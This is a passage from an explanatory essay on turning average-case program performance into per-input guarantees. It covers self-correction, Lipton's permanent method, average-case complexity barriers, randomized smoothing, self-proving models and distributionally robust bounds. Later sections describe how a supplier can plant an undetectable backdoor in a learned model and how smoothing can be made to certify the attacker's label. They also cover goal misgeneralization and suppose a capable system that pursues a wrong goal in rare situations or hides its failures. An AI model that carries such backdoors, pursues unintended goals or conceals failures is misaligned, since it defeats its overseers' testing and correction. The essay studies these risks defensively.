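2. Run P on x + r and on r.
3. Subtract the second result from the first.

Since r is uniformly random, P is wrong on r with probability 1%. Whatever x is, x + r is also uniformly random, so P is wrong on x + r with probability 1% too. The chance that at least one of the two results is wrong is at most 2%, and if both are right, their difference is f(x).

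The original 1% was a probability over inputs, whereas the 2% is a probability over the random choice of r and holds for every x, including those on which P itself always fails. Taking the majority answer from five runs, each with a fresh value of r, brings the error probability below one in 10,000. The method works whenever P's error rate is below 25%, because each run is then right more than half the time.

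Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this technique, called self-correction, in 1990. They paired each corrector with a tester that first checks the program, as *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes. The corrector needs only an average-case test, as long as the test uses the right distribution. Here that is the uniform distribution, which is easy to sample, unlike the universal distribution.

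The guarantee applies only to the combined procedure, because P alone is still a single row of the table and still fails on some inputs. Each value of r gives a different deterministic procedure, so the corrector is a mixture of rows. Yao's equality can show that a good mixture exists, but here we can write one down.

A corrector can turn success on average into success on every input if it can work out each answer from the program's outputs on random inputs, drawn from the distribution on which the program is usually right. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To find x + y, the corrector uses the program to compute x + u and y − u for a random u, then uses it again to add the results. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, so the majority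 answer over many runs is very likely to be correct.

That calculation assumes the errors are scattered at random. In the first call, x is fixed and only u varies. A malicious programmer could make the program wrong on every addition that starts with x, which is only one addition in n, and the first call would always fail. The corrector for f avoids this problem because each of its calls, taken separately, is equally likely to be on any input.

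### The permanent

Richard Lipton applied the same idea to the permanent, a much harder function. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products of n entries, with one entry from each row and no two from the same column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some of the products, and it is easy to compute. Nobody knows a fast method for the permanent, and Valiant proved in 1979 that computing it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even if every entry is 0 or 1.

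Suppose a program computes permanents modulo a prime p larger than n + 1, and is right on most matrices. To find the permanent of a particular matrix A:

1. Choose a matrix B uniformly at random.
2. Run the program on A + tB for t = 1, 2, …, n + 1.
3. Find the polynomial in t of degree at most n that passes through these n + 1 values.
4. Evaluate it at t = 0, which gives the permanent of A.

This works because each product in the permanent has n factors, and each factor contains t at most once, so the permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, and n + 1 values determine it. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let p be 101. The permanents at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 18, 28 and 40. The quadratic through these values is t² + 7t + 10. Setting t = 0 gives 10 for the permanent of A, which matches 1 × 4 + 2 × 3.

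Each matrix A + tB is uniformly random, because t isn't 0 and B is uniformly random. If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of matrices, the chance that at least one of the n + 1 results is wrong is at most (n + 1)ε. For n = 100, this bound is below 1/3 if the program is wrong on fewer than one matrix in 303.

Running the program at more values of t lets the method tolerate more errors. Suppose we run it at 400 values, with p above 400. Standard decoding methods for error-correcting codes recover a polynomial of degree 100 from 400 values if at most 149 are wrong. If the program errs on 10% of matrices, 40 values are wrong on average, so the chance that 150 or more are wrong is at most 40/150, or about 27%. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote makes failure as unlikely as we like.

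So a fast program that is correct on 90% of matrices would give a fast randomized algorithm for all of them, provided the 90% is measured over matrices with uniformly random entries modulo p. Even to compute the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, the corrector runs the program on matrices with other entries, so a program that works only on matrices of 0s and 1s would not help.

### Why most problems don't allow this

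Lipton's procedure is non-adaptive, which means it fixes all its questions before it receives any answers. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that such procedures probably can't turn success on average into success on every input for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, such as satisfiability.

An assignment that satisfies a formula is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable, but no one knows a general way to give short proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof if a non-adaptive procedure could solve satisfiability on every input by using any program that solves some NP problem on most inputs. These proofs could be checked quickly with the help of a fixed hint for each formula length. As *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) explains, this would collapse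 the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes built on NP, to its third level, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

The barrier remains even if the average-case program has an error rate of only 1/n^c, for any constant c. For n = 1,000 and c = 3, that is one error per billion inputs. The barrier also applies to any input distribution that one can sample efficiently, not just the uniform one.

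The permanent doesn't contradict this result. One can solve satisfiability by computing permanents, and Lipton's method reduces computing those permanents to computing permanents of random matrices. But the result concerns average-case problems in NP, and the permanent probably isn't in NP, because no one knows short proofs that a matrix has a given permanent.

Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* identifies two approaches that remain open. A procedure could choose later questions based on earlier answers, or it could use the average-case program's code instead of only running the program. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma's method for finding an algorithm's mistakes uses the code this way, since it turns the claim that the algorithm errs into a formula.

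Shuichi Hirahara has made progress on the second route. In 2018 he gave a worst-case to average-case reduction for estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. The reduction doesn't treat the average-case algorithm as a black box, so the barrier doesn't apply. But this estimation problem was not known to be NP-complete. In 2021 he proved that if certain NP problems take nearly exponential time in the worst case, some NP problem is hard on average. This assumption is much stronger than P ≠ NP.

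Self-correction needs a rule that turns any input into random test cases, and another that recovers the original answer from the program's answers to them. Neither rule has an obvious equivalent for an open-ended language task such as summarising a contract. One could give a model several paraphrases, but they would all be about the same contract, so they wouldn't resemble independent draws from the test distribution. If the model gets a clause wrong in one version, it may get it wrong in all of them.

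### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues apply self-correction to a learned model from an untrusted supplier. Their example is a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but the supplier has secretly made it approve returns from certain people. Cryptographic techniques can make such a backdoor undetectable, so Goldwasser and colleagues try to remove it without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see.

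In the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chose the input distribution and the trigger was random. Here the attacker chooses the model and the input x\*, but does not control the input distribution or the true labels. The defender runs the model without examining its weights. The defence is secure if its output is essentially the same for every sufficiently accurate model the attacker could supply.

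The defender can check the model's average accuracy with random samples. But the defender also has to assume that the true labels have a suitable form, and there is no general way to check that.

#### Linear and polynomial labels

Suppose each input is a list of n real numbers, drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region, and the true label is close to a linear function of the input. The method for f(x) = ax mod p doesn't carry over directly, because if u is a random point in the region, the distribution of x\* − u depends on the attacker's choice of x\*, and x\* − u might lie outside the region.

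Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x\* so that each point, taken separately, is uniformly distributed over the region. The model is therefore probably accurate at both. They draw a straight line through the model's two answers and extend it to x\*. They repeat this with new points and take the median, so that a few corrupted answers don't matter.

This method amplifies small errors. In a ball of radius 1 with n = 100 dimensions, almost all of the volume is near the surface. If x\* is at the centre, half the random points are more than 0.993 away from it. Extending a line back to the centre from points at distances 0.98 and 0.99 can multiply the errors in the model's answers by 197. In general, the errors grow in proportion to n. For the final answer to be within δ of the reference value, the model's answers must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs.

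In return, the result holds for every x\*, and the probability of failure quickly becomes negligible with more repetitions. The number of calls to the model doesn't depend on n. The defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n of them. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a second method uses some labelled examples to reduce the error growth slightly. It also prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer at x\* up or down.

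When the labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender chooses d + 1 points on a line and interpolates, as in Lipton's argument. But with real numbers, the errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. For n = 100 and d = 4, that is about 6.6 × 10¹², ignoring constants. Lipton's method avoids this because arithmetic modulo p is exact.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. On the ball in 100 dimensions, the zero function and (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, differ by less than 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball, but by 1 at the centre. A model that matches one of them on average is therefore little evidence of which one is right at the centre.

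#### Decision trees

Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. It applies when the inputs are strings of n bits and the true label is close to a sum of parity patterns, each with a weight of at least τ. A parity pattern depends only on whether the number of 1s in a fixed set of positions is odd or even. The defender uses the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to find which patterns the supplied model contains. All sufficiently accurate models contain the same patterns, so the attacker can't affect which ones the defender finds. The defender then estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples.

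Small decision trees have this form. For trees of depth 7 with 128 input bits, τ is 1/64, and the theorem requires the supplied model to be wrong on at most one input in about 590,000. This is much stricter than the tax model's 90% accuracy. Researchers believe that learning such trees from random examples alone takes more than polynomial time as n grows, so removing the backdoor can take less computation than training a new model.

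Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the method can't work for arbitrary labels. If each input's label is unrelated to the others, asking the model questions is no more useful than drawing labelled examples. Their results are all theorems, which they describe as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day protect real models. Whether the labels in real tasks have enough structure for the method to work remains an open question.

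### Noise around a single input

Randomized smoothing also combines a model's answers to random inputs, but these inputs are close to the one of interest. It therefore needs no algebraic structure, but its guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of that input.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate the size of that neighbourhood for image classifiers when the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ and independent for every pixel. Let p_A be the probability of the original classifier's most likely label for the noisy image, which is the label that the smoothed classifier returns, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every altered image within a distance of

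**R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

Here distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an alteration at distance 1 could turn one black pixel white or change 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

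To see why the formula holds, suppose there are only two labels. Altering the image moves the cloud of noisy copies. If the alteration is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the first label keeps most of its probability. That label loses the most probability when the original classifier separates the labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. In that case, its probability after an alteration of size d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius the formula gives for two labels. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone.

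No one can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from noisy copies of the image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius, but it also hides more of the image.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues report these results:

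| Radius | Right label, certified to this radius | Right label, unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate covers every alteration within the radius, but the 49% is an average over test images. A new image may have no certificate, and the smoothed classifier can give the same wrong label to an image and all its alterations within that radius.

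The last possibility is why Goldwasser and colleagues reject smoothing as a defence against backdoors. An attacker who knows the target x\* can corrupt the model's answers throughout a small region around it with almost no effect on average accuracy. All the noisy copies then get the attacker's label, and smoothing certifies that label. The attacker can't do this to self-correction, because self-correction queries the model on inputs drawn from the whole input distribution.

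In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence researchers had shown to be feasible on ImageNet. Later work extended it beyond the round regions that ordinary Gaussian noise gives. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that certify regions stretched in some directions, and mentions negative results about the method. Research continued in 2026, for example with the hybrid version mentioned earlier.

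### Answers that come with proofs

Self-correction and smoothing change how a system produces its answers. One can also leave the system as it is and check each answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer and then convince a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is a short program that people have written and analysed. It may query the model several times before it accepts or rejects.

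The verifier must be sound, which means that for every input and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most s. This must hold whatever the model does, even if it has the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. The model's success rate, by contrast, is an average, the probability that the verifier accepts when the input is drawn from a stated distribution.

The experiment uses the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. For 252 and 198, the GCD is 18, and the proof consists of the numbers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 18 divides both inputs. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. A model that answered 9 would have no valid proof to give, because adding integer multiples of 252 and 198 always produces a multiple of 18. No wrong answer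 can pass both checks, so s is 0.

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million weights on numbers up to 10,000, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

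In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own proofs and trained on those the verifier accepted. The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding a GCD. Models trained with only the first few steps proved answers for some pairs that need more steps, so they had learned more than how to carry out the steps they had seen.

With the last model, a user can rely on every answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects the other 4%, which include the wrong answers and about 2.6% that are right but lack a valid proof. The model and verifier together resemble Babai's Las Vegas algorithms, except that those give a real answer at least half the time on every input, so repeating them a few times nearly always produces one. The 4% is an average over pairs, so the model may fail on a particular pair however often the user tries.

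A developer can also use the same verifier only to provide rewards during training. Amit and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train language models, implements their method. If the developer then deploys the model without the verifier, users can rely only on the model's average success rate.

In principle, interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Models that write mathematical proofs for a checker such as Lean are another example. But someone has to define a right answer precisely enough to write a verifier and prove it sound. That is possible for computing a GCD, but much harder for judging whether a reply to a medical question is safe. The training methods of Amit and colleagues also require a separate model for each task, and their proof that training succeeds relies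 on simplifying assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this approach depends on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies learned verifiers instead. These could cover tasks for which nobody can write a verifier. But a learned verifier doesn't come with a proof of soundness, and testing it on sample answers only shows how often it accepts wrong answers on average.

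## Is there a useful guarantee between one test distribution and every input?

A test score describes a system's average performance under one distribution, while an input-universal guarantee covers every input. An intermediate guarantee bounds average performance under every distribution in some set. It is useful if the set includes the distribution that the system receives inputs from in use.

### Restricting the adversary

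In Yao's theorem, the adversary may choose any input distribution. Suppose it has to choose from a set U instead. The equality becomes:

**min over R of [ max over D in U of c(R, D) ] = max over D in U of [ min over a of c(a, D) ]**

Suruga (2025), in *Direct sum theorems beyond query complexity*, proves a general version for algorithms that learn about their input through queries. The set U must be non-empty, compact and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), and the cost must change continuously with the distribution.

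If U consists of all mixtures of k distributions, the finite theorem is enough. We make a new table with one column for each of the k distributions, where each entry is an algorithm's average cost under that distribution. Applying Yao's equality to this table gives the equality for U. For other sets, Suruga covers U with finitely many small balls, applies von Neumann's theorem to their centres, and uses continuity to bound the error away from the centres.

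The box problem shows why U must be convex. Suppose U contains only three distributions, one for each box, and each always puts the prize in its own box. A designer who moves second knows the box and opens only that one, while a designer who moves first still needs two openings on average. Adding all mixtures of the three distributions to U raises the right side from 1 to 2 and restores the equality. It doesn't change the left side, because an average under a mixture can't exceed the largest of the averages under its parts.

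Restricting the adversary can lower the game value. Suppose the three boxes had probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in testing, and that no box can become more than twice as likely in use. The order 1, 2, 3 averaged 1.3 openings in testing. The adversary's best permitted choice is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which raises this average to 1.6. No other order has a lower average under those probabilities, so the game value is 1.6, compared with 2 for an unrestricted adversary.

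### When each input can become only so much more common

The same kind of limit gives a bound for one particular system, as in the earlier case of prompts that become up to ten times as common. As before, e is the system's average failure rate under the test distribution D. Let D′ be the distribution in use, and suppose that D′(x) is at most D(x)/α for every input x, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Then:

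**failure rate in use = Σ D′(x) c(R, x) ≤ (1/α) Σ D(x) c(R, x) = e/α**

If the system fails on one test case in 10,000 and α is 0.01, so that no input is more than 100 times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 1%. If α is 0.0001, the bound is a trivial 100%.

The condition on D′ holds exactly when D is a mixture that contains D′ with weight α. D′ could therefore describe a group that makes up a share α of the test cases, like the Portuguese prompts in the earlier example.

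Testers can combine this with the 3/n rule. After n independent tests without a failure, the failure rate in every such group is below about 3/(αn), with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below about 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of the test distribution takes 30,000 tests without a failure. For groups as small as one case in 10,000, it takes three million.

If some inputs in use had no probability at all in testing, no positive α satisfies the condition and the bound no longer applies. A system can then get a perfect test score and still fail on every one of those inputs. Limiting their total share still limits the overall failure rate. If 99% of inputs in use come from the test distribution and the other 1% could be anything, a test failure rate of 0.01% means a failure rate in use of at most about 1.01%. Zuzic and colleagues mixed ordinary and adversarial training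 with a similar situation in mind, where a viral event or a change in advertisers' bidding can suddenly produce unfamiliar inputs.

### The worst subpopulation

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate how badly a fixed model does on the worst group that makes up at least a share α of the data. This is the average loss over the worst α of the distribution, known in finance as the conditional value-at-risk. In the box example with α = 0.5, the worst half of the cases includes all those with 3 or 2 openings and some with 1. Their average number of openings is (0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1)/0.5 = 1.6, as before. The simpler bound e/α would give 2.6.

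Li and colleagues define groups by chosen attributes, such as age and race, instead of by individual inputs, which can give a much lower worst-case failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.5% of English prompts, which make up 90% of the test, and on 5.5% of the rest. It fails on 1% overall, so for α = 0.05 the bound e/α is 20%. If groups can differ only in their mix of English and other prompts, the worst failure rate is 5.5%. This assumes that the prompts within each of those two categories stay the same.

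The attributes and α therefore have to come from knowledge of the application. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older makes up 5% of the data, so Li and colleagues suggest α = 0.05 for anyone who wants good performance for all such groups. One can also fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which the loss stays within that limit, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness.

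For each case, the tester sees a single loss, not the average loss among people with the same attributes. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict that average, then correct for the second model's errors when they estimate the tail.

A smaller α protects smaller groups but weakens the guarantee. The bounds in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) contain a factor of 1/α or 1/α², so they are tightest at α = 1, the plain average. One therefore can't choose α by looking for the tightest bound. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses the tail average in training as a practical substitute for the loss level that only a small fraction of random draws exceed.

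### Training for several distributions at once

A developer may also be able to list the distributions that matter, such as data from k hospitals. Training for the worst of them is called group distributionally robust optimization, and multi-distribution learning is the theory of how much data this needs. The goal is a classifier whose highest error on any of the k distributions is within ε of the lowest such error that any single classifier in a given class can achieve. By the argument about mixtures, this guarantee also covers every mixture of the k distributions.

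*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) describes the usual approach as a zero-sum game between a learner who chooses classifiers and an adversary who chooses a mixture of the k distributions. The adversary only has to compare k averages, which avoids the main obstacle to using Hedge on a large learned system, the search for a worst input.

*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of (d + k)/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension of the class and k is the number of distributions. This matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Learning a single distribution takes about d/ε² samples, so each further distribution adds only about 1/ε². For d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs about 404,000 samples in total, while learning the ten distributions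 separately would take about four million. The algorithm saves samples by choosing which distribution to sample next based on the results so far.

The algorithm outputs a randomized classifier, which reduces the amount of data needed in this setting. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the output has to be a single deterministic classifier from the class, some problems require on the order of dk/ε² samples, which removes the reduction.

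Noisy labels can also make the guarantee more expensive. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, assume that one classifier in the class is the best possible for every distribution, but that some labels are wrong. With a single distribution and a constant noise rate, about d/ε samples are enough, as they are without noise. With k distributions and a quarter of the labels wrong, the requirement is at least on the order of:

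**d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)**

For d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1.1 million samples, compared with 110,000 without noise. Most of the extra samples are used for checking. Telling whether a classifier's error is 26% or the best possible 25% takes on the order of 10,000 samples from each distribution. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no method can do without these extra samples, even if it may output a different classifier for each distribution.

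The guarantee is still an average within each distribution, so a classifier can meet it for all ten hospitals while always failing on the same rare kind of scan. The guarantee covers an eleventh hospital only if its data resemble a mixture of the data from the other ten.

### Minimax regret and the wrong goal

A developer may not know which situations to list. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal misgeneralization, a case where this is dangerous. The trained system remains capable in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing an unintended goal.

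Their example is a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, "go to the corner" earns almost as much reward as "go to the cheese". Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of training mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0 in those mazes and the maximum of 1 in the rest. Its average reward is 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could therefore produce this mouse, which would earn nothing if the cheese were always elsewhere.

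Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also consider an adversary that chooses mazes to maximise the mouse's regret, which is the best achievable reward in a maze minus the reward the mouse earns. If the mouse ignores the cheese, this adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. Their second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward under every distribution of mazes.

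Because the policy can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore at most ε on average under any distribution. If the policy sees only part of the maze, the bound is weaker, because there may be no single policy that is optimal in every maze.

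Using regret instead of low reward matters when some mazes can't be solved. An adversary that minimises reward could choose those mazes every time, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing one.

#### The experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds: the cheese and the corner, cheese that is usually on a dish, and a maze with keys and chests. In the last one, an agent following the misleading goal collects more keys than there are chests to open. The true and misleading goals conflicted in 0.001% to 10% of training mazes, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The researchers then tested the agents on mazes where the goals usually conflict.

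The experiment compared ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes with two adversarial methods. Prioritized level replay stores mazes with high estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same but also randomly edits the stored mazes.

- With ordinary training, the agent pursued the wrong goal unless conflicting mazes made up about 10% of the training in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task.
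- In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when conflicting mazes made up 1%.
- When ACCEL had the exact maximum reward for each maze, it was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

That last version used a graph algorithm to solve each maze, which is rarely possible outside toy problems. The more realistic version treated the best reward the agent had earned so far in a maze as the maximum possible. In the key task, this made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely earns a high reward by chance when there are few chests, so the method underestimated the regret of the mazes that mattered most.

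Inputs that never appear in training were again a problem. If no training maze had a conflict, replay could not find such a maze, and ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create one.

The theorem avoids this by assuming an adversary that can reach every maze. It also assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual mazes. Its guarantee covers every maze in the specified set and no others, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that current methods don't always find the policy it describes.

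### Which standard does AI safety need?

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes situations, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes ones, where a single action can be catastrophic and avoiding worst-case failures becomes important. Much of the dispute over standards is about which situation a given AI system is in, and whether anyone can meet the stricter standard.

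#### The case for covering every input

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backdoor game, argued in 2018 that an average-case guarantee on the training distribution isn't enough for safety. His reason was that powerful systems that fail catastrophically might quickly cause irreversible damage, so they must not fail too badly, even on new distributions and even with small probability. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with methods like today's might be impossible.

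*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, under which it is enough for a model to behave acceptably on every input and perform well on average. The guarantee for every input then only has to cover a separate table, with entries of 1 for unacceptable behaviour and 0 for everything else.

The strongest argument for this standard is that the inputs a system receives in use may depend on its weaknesses. An attacker who finds one bad prompt can send it every time, so α can be as small as that prompt's test probability. A capable system with the wrong goal could have a similar effect if it recognised, or helped to bring about, the rare situations in which it could act on that goal. Greater capability doesn't necessarily help. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) noted that even superhuman game-playing systems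 were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and warned that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) note that making a system more robustly capable could make matters worse if it pursues the wrong goal.

High stakes make averages inadequate even without an adversary. Suppose a service makes 100 million decisions a day and a single failure would be irreversible. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, the failure rate must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. By the 3/n rule, showing this requires about 11 trillion tests without a failure, which is about 300 years of the service's traffic.

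The main objection is that nobody can provide the stricter guarantee for a general-purpose language model. The safety theorem of Wen and colleagues (2026) covers every prompt, but only at an equilibrium that their trained model didn't reach. Hanashiro and colleagues show that even checking near-optimal performance on a list of known distributions can take more data than learning does. A developer who waits for a bound on every prompt may never deploy anything. Supporters of the standard can accept this and reply that the lack of a guarantee doesn't make a catastrophic failure any less likely.

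#### The case for distributions and monitoring

Christiano also set out the argument for relying on average performance, in *low stakes alignment*. If each decision matters little, average performance is enough, and a change in the inputs is tolerable. The system may do badly at first, but its developers keep retraining it on new data, and the total harm before it adapts is small.

He compares this to a regret bound in online learning, like the one for Hedge. For a million decisions and a million candidate policies, Hedge's total loss exceeds that of the best single policy by at most about 2,600 times the largest possible loss from one decision. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one an adversary chooses, so it doesn't depend on a test distribution. If the system can only issue refunds of up to $50, the excess is at most about $131,000, or 13 cents per decision. The bound is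 useless if one bad decision could be irreversible, because it allows about 2,600 of them.

Hedge's bound also requires feedback on the loss from each decision, including the losses the other policies would have had. Christiano acknowledges that for neural networks we usually can't prove much of this kind. An undetected failure produces no correction, and the argument would also fail for a system that hides its failures, even if each one were small. One response is to have the system recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this as an alternative when no conflicting situations are available before deployment. But the part that recognises unfamiliar situations is usually a learned system too, and it also fails on some inputs.

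For the refund system, evidence from a test distribution, combined with monitoring, seems adequate because the limit on refunds doesn't depend on the network behaving well. The same evidence is much weaker for a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent. Attackers choose the prompts, and retraining the filter can't take back instructions that someone has already received.
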